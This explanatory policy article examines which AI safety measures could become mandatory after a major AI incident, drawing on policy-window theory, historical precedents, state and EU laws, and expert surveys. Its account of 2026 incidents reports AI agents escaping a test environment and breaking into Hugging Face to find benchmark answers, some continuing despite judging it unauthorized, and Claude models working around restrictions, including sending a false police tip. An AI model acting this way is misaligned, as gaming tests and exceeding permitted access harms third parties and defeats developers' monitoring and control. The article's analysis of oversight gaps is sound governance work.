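# Which AI safety measures could be made mandatory soon after a major AI incident

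## Why disasters lead to rules built from what already exists

AI safety measures are steps that companies, outside bodies and governments take to find dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI systems and to limit the harm those systems can cause. They include pre-release tests, independent audits, incident reports to governments, labels on AI-generated images and text, and restrictions on who can use the most capable models. Most began as voluntary practices at the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since made some of them legal duties.

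A serious accident or attack involving AI would probably lead governments to impose more such duties quickly. What a government could require in the first days, months or two years afterwards depends heavily on which safeguards already exist in a form that officials can write into a rule. Disasters in oil shipping, railways and nuclear power were also followed by new regulation, and political scientists largely agree on how this happens.

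### Policy windows and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon examined how issues reach the US federal government's agenda. He divided policymaking into three separate "streams" (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*). In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals. In the politics stream, the people in power acquire a motive to act, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or an election has changed who governs. A large change in policy needs all three to meet during a short "window of opportunity", usually called a policy window, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

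Kingdon argued that advocates prepare a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. He rejected the textbook order, in which officials find a problem, study the possible answers and pick the best, because public attention moves on long before a new proposal is ready. Proposals circulate for years among researchers, congressional staff, budget offices and interest groups, who ask whether an idea is technically feasible, what it will cost, and whether specialists, the public and elected officials would accept it. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If that is right, the lack of a usable AI safeguard can push the issue off the agenda, as well as leaving a law with little to require.

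Disasters open many of these windows, but not every disaster opens one. Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, wrote in a 2018 workshop paper that he found Kingdon's idea of a "focusing event" too broad and worked with a narrower one. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes the definition of a potential focusing event as one that is "sudden, relatively rare", harmful or a sign of harm to come, concentrated on one area or community, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will lead a government to act. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States draw intense attention but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with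 its own version of the problem.

DeLeo and colleagues also report that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which more often open as experience of a problem accumulates. The case they study, COVID-19, doesn't meet Birkland's definition because experts had expected a pandemic and it struck no single place, yet it dominated the agendas of Congress and the press. A long run of AI-assisted frauds and break-ins would resemble the pandemic more than the oil spill, and a government might respond to it piecemeal. A new statute also doesn't prove that anyone has learned from a disaster. According to the same review, many post-disaster policies simply send more money to existing institutions.

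### A precedent from the railways

Positive train control automatically stops a train when a collision or derailment is imminent. It was an old idea when Congress made it compulsory. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, had kept it on its "Most Wanted List" every year since 1990, and the Burlington Northern railway had demonstrated a version on 250 miles of track between 1987 and 1992, according to Inside GNSS's *Positive Train Control Postponed*. Several collisions followed, including one in 2008 between a Metrolink passenger train and a Union Pacific freight train, which the Federal Railroad Administration names as a cause of the mandate. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law on October 16, 2008, and gave the railways until December 31, 2015, to install the system.

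The Act defined what the system had to do but did not describe it in technical terms (Congressional Research Service, *Positive Train Control (PTC)*). The railway regulator had to supply the technical requirements afterwards. In September 2015 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reported that most railways expected to miss the deadline. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) attributed this to the breadth and complexity of the system. On October 29, 2015, two months before the deadline, an extension to the end of 2018 became law (Reyes 2018, testimony to the House transportation committee). Railways that met certain conditions could have until December 31, 2020.

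The collisions led to the law passing when it did, but how soon railways could comply depended largely on the state of the technology. A trial on 250 miles had shown that the idea worked, but not that dozens of railways could fit compatible equipment across most of the national network. Railways could also save money by delaying, and one case is not enough to tell how much of the delay came from technical difficulty and how much from reluctance to pay. However, the regulator had been warning for years that the 2015 deadline was impractical.

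### When warning events led to agreements

Many people who work on AI governance expect a "warning shot", an event that makes extreme future risks vivid without being a global catastrophe, to push countries into cooperating. A post on The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and geopolitics, reviewed well-known cases to see whether such events had led to treaties. It found that agreements were more likely where five conditions already held: an institution able to convene states, clear evidence of what caused the harm, harm that crossed borders, aligned political interests, and solutions ready for use.

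The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, states had negotiated two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, the Soviet Union already belonged to it, and the agency's staff could draft treaties. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had produced no treaty because the harm stayed inside one country. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

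The ozone layer gives the clearest evidence that available solutions matter. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying it, but the chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. In 1985 researchers discovered the hole over Antarctica. By then the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes, which led it to support the regulation it had opposed, and the United Nations Environment Programme had built the framework for a treaty. Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. After COVID-19 emerged, by contrast, countries agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and spent over three years on it. The resulting agreement has no direct enforcement authority, and the United States has not joined it.

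The post presents these conditions as a rough guide and notes that they overlap. It covers only a few cases, selected partly because people in AI governance already cite them, and several conditions were present at once in the successes, so the cases can't show how much the ready solution contributed by itself. Treaties are also harder to get than national rules. Three Mile Island led to major reforms at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission but no agreement between states.

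Chatham House, the London policy institute, similarly argues that crises mostly activate existing mechanisms and seldom create new ones. Its example is a US-led draft amendment to bring HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, under the Montreal Protocol. The draft was ready for years before it gained political support and states adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Chatham House wants governments to prepare in advance "off-the-shelf" agreements for an AI crisis.

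### What counts as a major AI incident

A major AI incident is one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm severe enough to make governments act. Several laws set numerical thresholds for the worst cases. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that anyone could find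 elsewhere does not count.

New York and Illinois copied this definition. The number in it is a political choice. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 or more deaths or serious injuries instead, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final text, on the New York State Senate's site, also excludes falls in share value from the damage that counts, so investors' losses in a stock-market crash would not be enough to reach the threshold.

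These laws have a second, broader category, the "critical safety incident", which triggers reporting duties. It covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after a developer loses control of the model. Even if no one is hurt, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

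Politicians do not wait for 50 deaths before acting. Three Mile Island prompted government action even though it caused no immediate deaths and released a negligible amount of radiation. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face suggests that an AI event can also prompt government action while falling well short of the catastrophic threshold.

### The laws that already bind frontier developers

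The three state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to report critical safety incidents and to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the broadest law of its kind in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes much the same duties, with a shorter reporting deadline and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits by independent third parties, and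 is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's summary, providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that come with its abilities.

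| Law | Signed | Duties begin | Later dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | | DLA Piper |
| New York RAISE Act | December 19, 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | | Wiley |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Morrison Foerster |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2, 2025 | Commission can enforce from August 2, 2026 | European Commission |

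In early December 2026, only the Californian and European duties apply. The state laws have effects beyond their own states because the developers they cover operate nationwide, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. But an executive order President Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

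### The forms a mandate can take

A mandate is a requirement backed by a law or by an official order with penalties. The fastest kind is an order issued under existing powers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is unclear how fast the Commission would use these powers in an emergency. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look too small for the work.

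An order can only use authority that some earlier law has granted. A president can issue one without Congress, but the December 2025 executive order, for example, instructs federal agencies and puts no duty on developers. Chatham House therefore proposes that governments pass emergency powers laws before a crisis. These laws would define what triggers the powers, let governments demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, and have courts check misuse.

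Agency rules usually come next. They also need a statute to authorize them, as the train-control regulations did. New York's new office already has that authority for rules on what developers must disclose after a critical safety incident. State laws are slower. SB 53 took almost nine months from proposal to signature and applied three months later. The RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025, was then amended, and applies about eighteen months after it passed.

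Federal and EU laws are normally the slowest. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. There are exceptions, such as the train-control mandate, which Congress passed in the same year as the Metrolink collision. But a shock can shorten the time a law takes to pass far more than the time companies need to comply. The EU has had this problem with AI too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. According to Lawfare, the delay would depend on when the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance are ready.

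Voluntary accords differ from all of these because a company or country that abandons one faces no legal penalty. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, which followed the burst of public interest in ChatGPT, produced only non-binding declarations. But accords often supply the content of later mandates. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law requires every large developer to publish one. It also requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, and developers can comply by using the "system card" or "model card" they were already publishing.

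## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes it as the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models, acting on their own, compromised an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish. The break-in hurt nobody, but it alarmed politicians. Their response over the next four and a half months partly tests the idea that governments turn first to measures that already exist.

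### The break-in and who noticed it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in software and write working attacks on them. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage. Both worked as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the open internet.

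The agents broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the break-in were among those 198. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorized but carried on, while others refused to take part.

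From July 11 to 13, the agents worked their way into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 26 that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, using software that relies on language models to sort security alerts. It closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. A law requiring such filters would need an exception for people investigating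 attacks. On July 16, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the attack.

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. OpenAI went public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

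In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention any earlier warnings. The August documents list several:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
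- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have led it to act sooner. It also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on much of its other work but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI made it after improving the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour. Even so, OpenAI's monitoring fell short more in coverage than in technology. A rule that required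 developers to monitor internal tests as closely as public products would have required OpenAI to do something it largely knew how to do.

No such rule existed, and OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the incident either. Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. They also judge that the incident fell below the reporting thresholds in the three state laws, presumably because nobody was hurt. OpenAI called the research model "pre-release" on July 21, but clarified a week later that it was an internal prototype. Rules that apply only once a company releases a model would never cover it. Covino and colleagues therefore want the government's voluntary testing framework to apply from internal deployment, when a developer starts using a model inside the company.

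Public knowledge of the incident depends mostly on what the two companies chose to disclose. OpenAI published a great deal and brought in two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, which published their own report. OpenAI also restricted its own work. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it later paused part of the training of models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

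### The official response, counted from July 21

The table counts days from OpenAI's announcement. Counting from Hugging Face's disclosure would add five days to every figure.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | July 21 | Senator Mark Warner unveils a bill to require government testing of the most advanced models | Proposed law |
| 2 | July 23 | Two members of the House introduce a bill on emergency shutdowns | Proposed law |
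| 13 | August 3 | The Trump administration says that its framework for testing models is finished | Voluntary |
| 70 | September 29 | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety controls | Voluntary |
| 80 | October 9 | News reports describe a federal directive on incident reporting | Executive directive |
| 135 | December 3 | The six companies agree dates for carrying out the accord | Voluntary |

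The first two steps came too quickly to be fresh responses. Warner's office had shown his plan to the news site Axios before he unveiled it (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*), and a comprehensive legislative framework takes time to write. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency. They may have drafted it earlier too, which would fit Kingdon's account of solutions that exist before the problem they are applied to.

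Work on the testing framework had also already begun. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to press accounts that Fortune (2026) cites. On August 3 the administration announced that it had met its deadline, but did not say what the document contained or when companies would start to use it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to ask about what they called the government's "unpredictable approach" to overseeing frontier AI. They were referring partly to the export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two new Anthropic models in June and lifted later that month. Those controls were binding, took effect quickly and rested on powers the department already held, but they came before the break-in and had a different cause.

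There was also a diplomatic result, though a much smaller one than the conventions that followed Chernobyl. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A few days later, Trump played down the idea of cooperating with China at all, saying the United States was ahead.

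### The September accord

On September 29 Trump met technology executives at the White House and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump signed the accord, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

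The website of China National Radio, 央广网, in *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), sets out the four commitments in some detail. Each company promises to have:

1. internal controls and monitoring that stop its models from breaking into or accessing technical systems in unintended ways;
2. an internal team that keeps those controls working and corrects existing problems;
3. an independent outside body that assesses how well the controls work;
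4. an independent committee of the board of directors that makes sure the company fixes every problem found.

The first of these reads like a description of what went wrong in July. The companies also agreed to watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to work out common standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

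Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had promised to. That made the accord easy to sign, but it also limits how much the accord can have changed. The accord may still matter later, because the signatories wrote that it "may make sense" over time to turn the steps into laws and regulations, as California did with safety frameworks in SB 53. Critics doubted that the promises would hold in the meantime. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that reducing the risks takes legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. Amodei, who had signed, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

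The four steps would give a legislator a good outline for a bill but few details. The summaries of the accord include an outside assessor and a set of controls, but no way to judge whether the controls are good enough. The accord also had no timetable at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed on one with the administration's AI task force only on December 3, and that it includes a deadline for hiring outside auditors.

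### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, acted on outside systems without permission. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

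In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam. Fortune reported the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The false tip did far less damage than the Hugging Face break-in but took much longer to come to light. Hugging Face had a security team looking for intruders, while a junk message on a public form gives people little reason to investigate. A reporting rule that depends on the victim noticing, or that applies only to serious harm, is most likely to miss small incidents like this one. News of the federal incident-reporting directive came out on the same day as Anthropic's disclosure, but that is not evidence that one led to the other.

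### Why the response took this form

Congress had passed no federal AI safety statute by early December. The steps in the table that went beyond a proposal either had the companies' consent or came from the executive branch without a vote in Congress. This is consistent with governments under pressure using whatever tools they already have, but also with the White House not wanting binding rules.

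Trump would probably have preferred a voluntary accord however many well-made mandates were available. He signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, seven months before the break-in. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet from June 2026, states the administration's position that government should work with innovators, "not stifle them". Hours before he announced the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI and rejected calls for "guardrails".

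Congress had bills to vote on in July, one introduced on the day of OpenAI's announcement and the other two days later. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reported that month that lawmakers had reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI. The administration's opposition and the division in Congress therefore explain why no statute passed better than a lack of available measures does. The availability of measures better explains the content of the accord, since its signatories were partly agreeing to what they already did.

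Passing a bill also doesn't make a measure ready to enforce. The Lieu–Moran bill leaves a federal agency to decide which companies, models and incidents it would cover, which could take months after a vote. The railway regulator had to make the same kind of decisions after the train-control mandate.

The election calendar probably played a part too. The midterms were on November 3, and Warner had made AI a defining issue of his race, according to Curi. A campaign gives politicians a reason to introduce bills whether or not the bills can pass, and it usually keeps Congress away from Washington for much of the autumn. The campaign may also help explain the accord. Opposition to new data centres had spread in both parties, and Trump said that at the same White House meeting the companies agreed to support local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives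 sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* described mounting calls for tighter guardrails, and this public unease about AI gave the president a motive that did not depend on the Hugging Face break-in. But pressure that came only from the campaign should have faded after the vote, and a month later the administration was still getting the companies to commit to dates.

A simpler explanation for the lack of a statute is that there was too little time to pass one. Even SB 53, which California's legislature wanted, took about twice the 135 days that the table covers, so passing a contested federal law in that time would have been quick. Congress can act faster after a disaster, though. President Bush signed the train-control mandate 34 days after the Metrolink collision in California, which killed 25 people.

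None of the 2026 incidents described here killed anyone, which is the main limit on what we can learn from them. Hugging Face lost some data and much staff time. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies went on to work together. No bereaved families testified before Congress, and no victim publicly demanded punishment. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how governments would respond to a true disaster, and come closer to showing how they respond to a serious warning, when doing little still causes little harm.

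A disaster would change the politics much more than the measures available. It might break the deadlock in Congress, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did, and a president who had opposed AI rules might drop his objection within days if dozens of people died. Officials would still start with export controls and other existing powers, the state laws, the texts of the July bills and the four steps of the accord. How much these could achieve would depend on which of them companies could carry out and inspectors could check.

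## How to tell whether a measure is ready to mandate

Experts can favour a safeguard, and several legislatures can write it into law, without anyone being able to enforce it. The seven tests below, devised for this reference, are meant to identify that problem before a law depends on the safeguard. No government uses them as a set, but each is based on something that has already weakened a rule or could easily do so.

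1. A written specification exists, with enough detail for a company to know what it must do.
2. An outsider can check compliance without relying on the company's word.
3. Enough qualified people and organizations exist to do the checking.
4. There is evidence that the measure reduces the harm in question.
5. The government has the legal authority to require it, or could easily get that authority.
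6. Companies can comply within months.
7. A mistake is cheap and reversible.

### What goes wrong when a test fails

Without a specification, neither companies nor officials know what counts as compliance. The Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's newest model and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of users. According to SmarterX, Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, worried afterward, in 2026, that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company would have to do to get a model approved for broad release.

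Outsiders may be unable to check compliance with a rule, or even to know whom it covers. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, depends on training figures that developers rarely publish, so outsiders rely on estimates from groups such as the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The list did not include Anthropic's more capable Mythos model, announced the month before, probably because the company had not disclosed how much computing it used. SB 53 partly addresses this problem, since the text on AGORA requires California's Department of Technology to look for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

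A duty to undergo checks also means little if few people can carry them out. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to use outside evaluators but excuses a company that cannot find suitable ones, so the duty is weaker where expertise is scarce. Evaluators may also need computing power. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warns that only people with access to large amounts of it can do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable.

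An unproven measure can reassure the public without reducing the danger. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) give the example of watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content. Governments in Europe and the United States took up watermarking while it was still unclear whether existing methods could achieve what policymakers wanted.

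Without the legal authority to mandate a measure, a government must rely on companies' goodwill or on powers meant for other purposes. In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Mythos to the public because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision. In June the government resorted to export controls on Mythos and a related model, Fable. These were a poor fit because they blocked access only for people who were not US citizens, and the danger could just as easily come from an American user.

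If an industry cannot comply with a rule by the deadline, the government must either punish all of it or move the date, as Congress did for train control. The problem is worse after a disaster, when the public has been told that the new rule will protect them.

Mistakes are hardest to undo when a statute fixes a technical detail. An early version of New York's RAISE Act specifically covered "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable distilled model. Other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the rule would not have covered, and legislators dropped the reference before the law was final. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can apply the strictest duties to a smaller model by designating it, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature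 must enact.

### Three verdicts

A measure is *ready now* if it passes all seven tests, or falls short only in ways that officials could fix after the duty begins. It is *ready in part or within about a year* if a narrower version passes today, or if money, hiring or a new statute could fill the gaps in that time. It is *not ready* if it depends on knowledge nobody has yet, such as a reliable way to measure what the law would require.

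The tests don't carry equal weight. A government that spends more can draft a specification sooner and train inspectors faster, but it can't guarantee a scientific result by a certain date. Failures on evidence or outside checking usually take longest to fix. A cheap, reversible measure needs less evidence. A plausible argument may be enough to justify making companies send an extra report, but not to justify making them stop selling a product that hospitals use.

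A measure that is ready to mandate may still be too weak to prevent the next disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports the judgments of 272 international experts. They expected practical safeguards to reduce harm, but still put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent for five risks.

### What experts have said about feasibility

The most optimistic findings come from late 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since. In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination to judge 27 measures for their paper *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). The 76 who completed the survey rated how much each measure would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. They could mark a measure "not feasible"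 if the science was too immature for anyone to implement it robustly.

Uuk and colleagues reported that at least 91 percent of respondents considered each measure technically feasible, because no more than 9 percent marked any measure "not feasible." Respondents rated incident reporting the most effective, with 70 to 91 percent agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. For assessments done before release, 70 to 86 percent agreed that risk assessments would work, and 62 to 87 percent agreed that third-party audits would.

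The feasibility figure is less reliable than it looks. Respondents counted as agreeing unless they marked a measure "not feasible", so the figure probably includes people who gave the question little thought. Only 24 of the 76 commented on feasibility, and many of their comments expressed doubt. Several thought that "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, was too new and unreliable. Checking customers' identities received the most "not feasible" marks, although banks have done it for decades, so some respondents may have been thinking of practical obstacles rather than immature science. Only six respondents worked in industry, where people know most about what compliance involves.

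Respondents were also instructed to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it well and that a capable regulator supervised them. Their answers therefore leave out most of what a government would need to know about legal authority, inspectors and compliance. The survey is useful evidence about whether specialists expect a measure to work under good conditions, but it can't show whether those conditions exist.

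The think tank RAND reached much more pessimistic conclusions a few months later. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts judged 11 categories of legal and policy measure over three rounds. They found the desirability and feasibility of most categories uncertain, and by the end they had grown more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them.

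The RAND panel rated voluntary safety standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks as the most promising measures. It rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. The panel also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

Third-party audits rank near the top of one study and near the bottom of the other, largely because the studies asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure was technically possible and would work if a law required it. The RAND panel also had to consider whether such a law was desirable and likely, and it met in the first weeks of an administration that opposed AI regulation. The panels also differed in makeup, and both were small. Academics and non-profit staff made up 80 percent of the respondents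 to the 2024 survey. A measure with poor federal prospects can still become state law, as Illinois's audit requirement did.

A major AI incident would change political feasibility much faster than technical feasibility. A Congress that would never have required audits might do so within weeks, while the number of competent auditors stayed the same. RAND's forecasts about federal action would be much less useful after a disaster, but its panel's doubts about whether strict rules are a good idea would still be relevant, since deaths don't by themselves prove that a particular rule would have prevented them.

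Whether the agencies could carry out a measure is a separate question. The law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) distinguishes the technical feasibility of AI regulation from its institutional feasibility. The best recent data on institutions come from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China. The report uses public documents to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas, placing each country in one of five tiers per indicator. It treats the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

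Sixteen of the 24 countries had such arrangements for setting and updating AI standards, and ten had them for companies' safety disclosures. Only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, the measure that specialists rated most highly in 2024. Five had them for controlling how companies deploy AI, which includes powers to suspend or withdraw a system.

These counts may understate what governments could do in an emergency. They exclude general cybersecurity and data-protection rules, many of which officials could use after an AI incident, and a lack of published evidence doesn't prove that an arrangement is missing. For indicators about implementation, the method reasonably required a record of enforcement, exercises or actual responses, since a country can adopt a rule without carrying it out.

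### Does repetition show readiness?

CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026: six bills and laws from US states, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine included four duties for developers: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of their models, and reduce those risks.

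The nine groups of drafters worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same answer independently. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, backed a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair on the code and co-wrote the expert report that shaped California's later law. He is also an author of the 2024 survey, though the paper states that the work began before his role on the code and is unrelated to it. Mostly the same few companies lobbied over every text.

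Later texts also copied earlier ones. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect" in which New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards the wording of SB 53 after California passed that mild law. It calls the shared duties a minimum common denominator that the companies and other interested parties could accept. Drafters often dropped stricter duties because of industry opposition, so a measure's absence from these texts is not good evidence that it would fail. Legislators removed outside evaluations, for example, from drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

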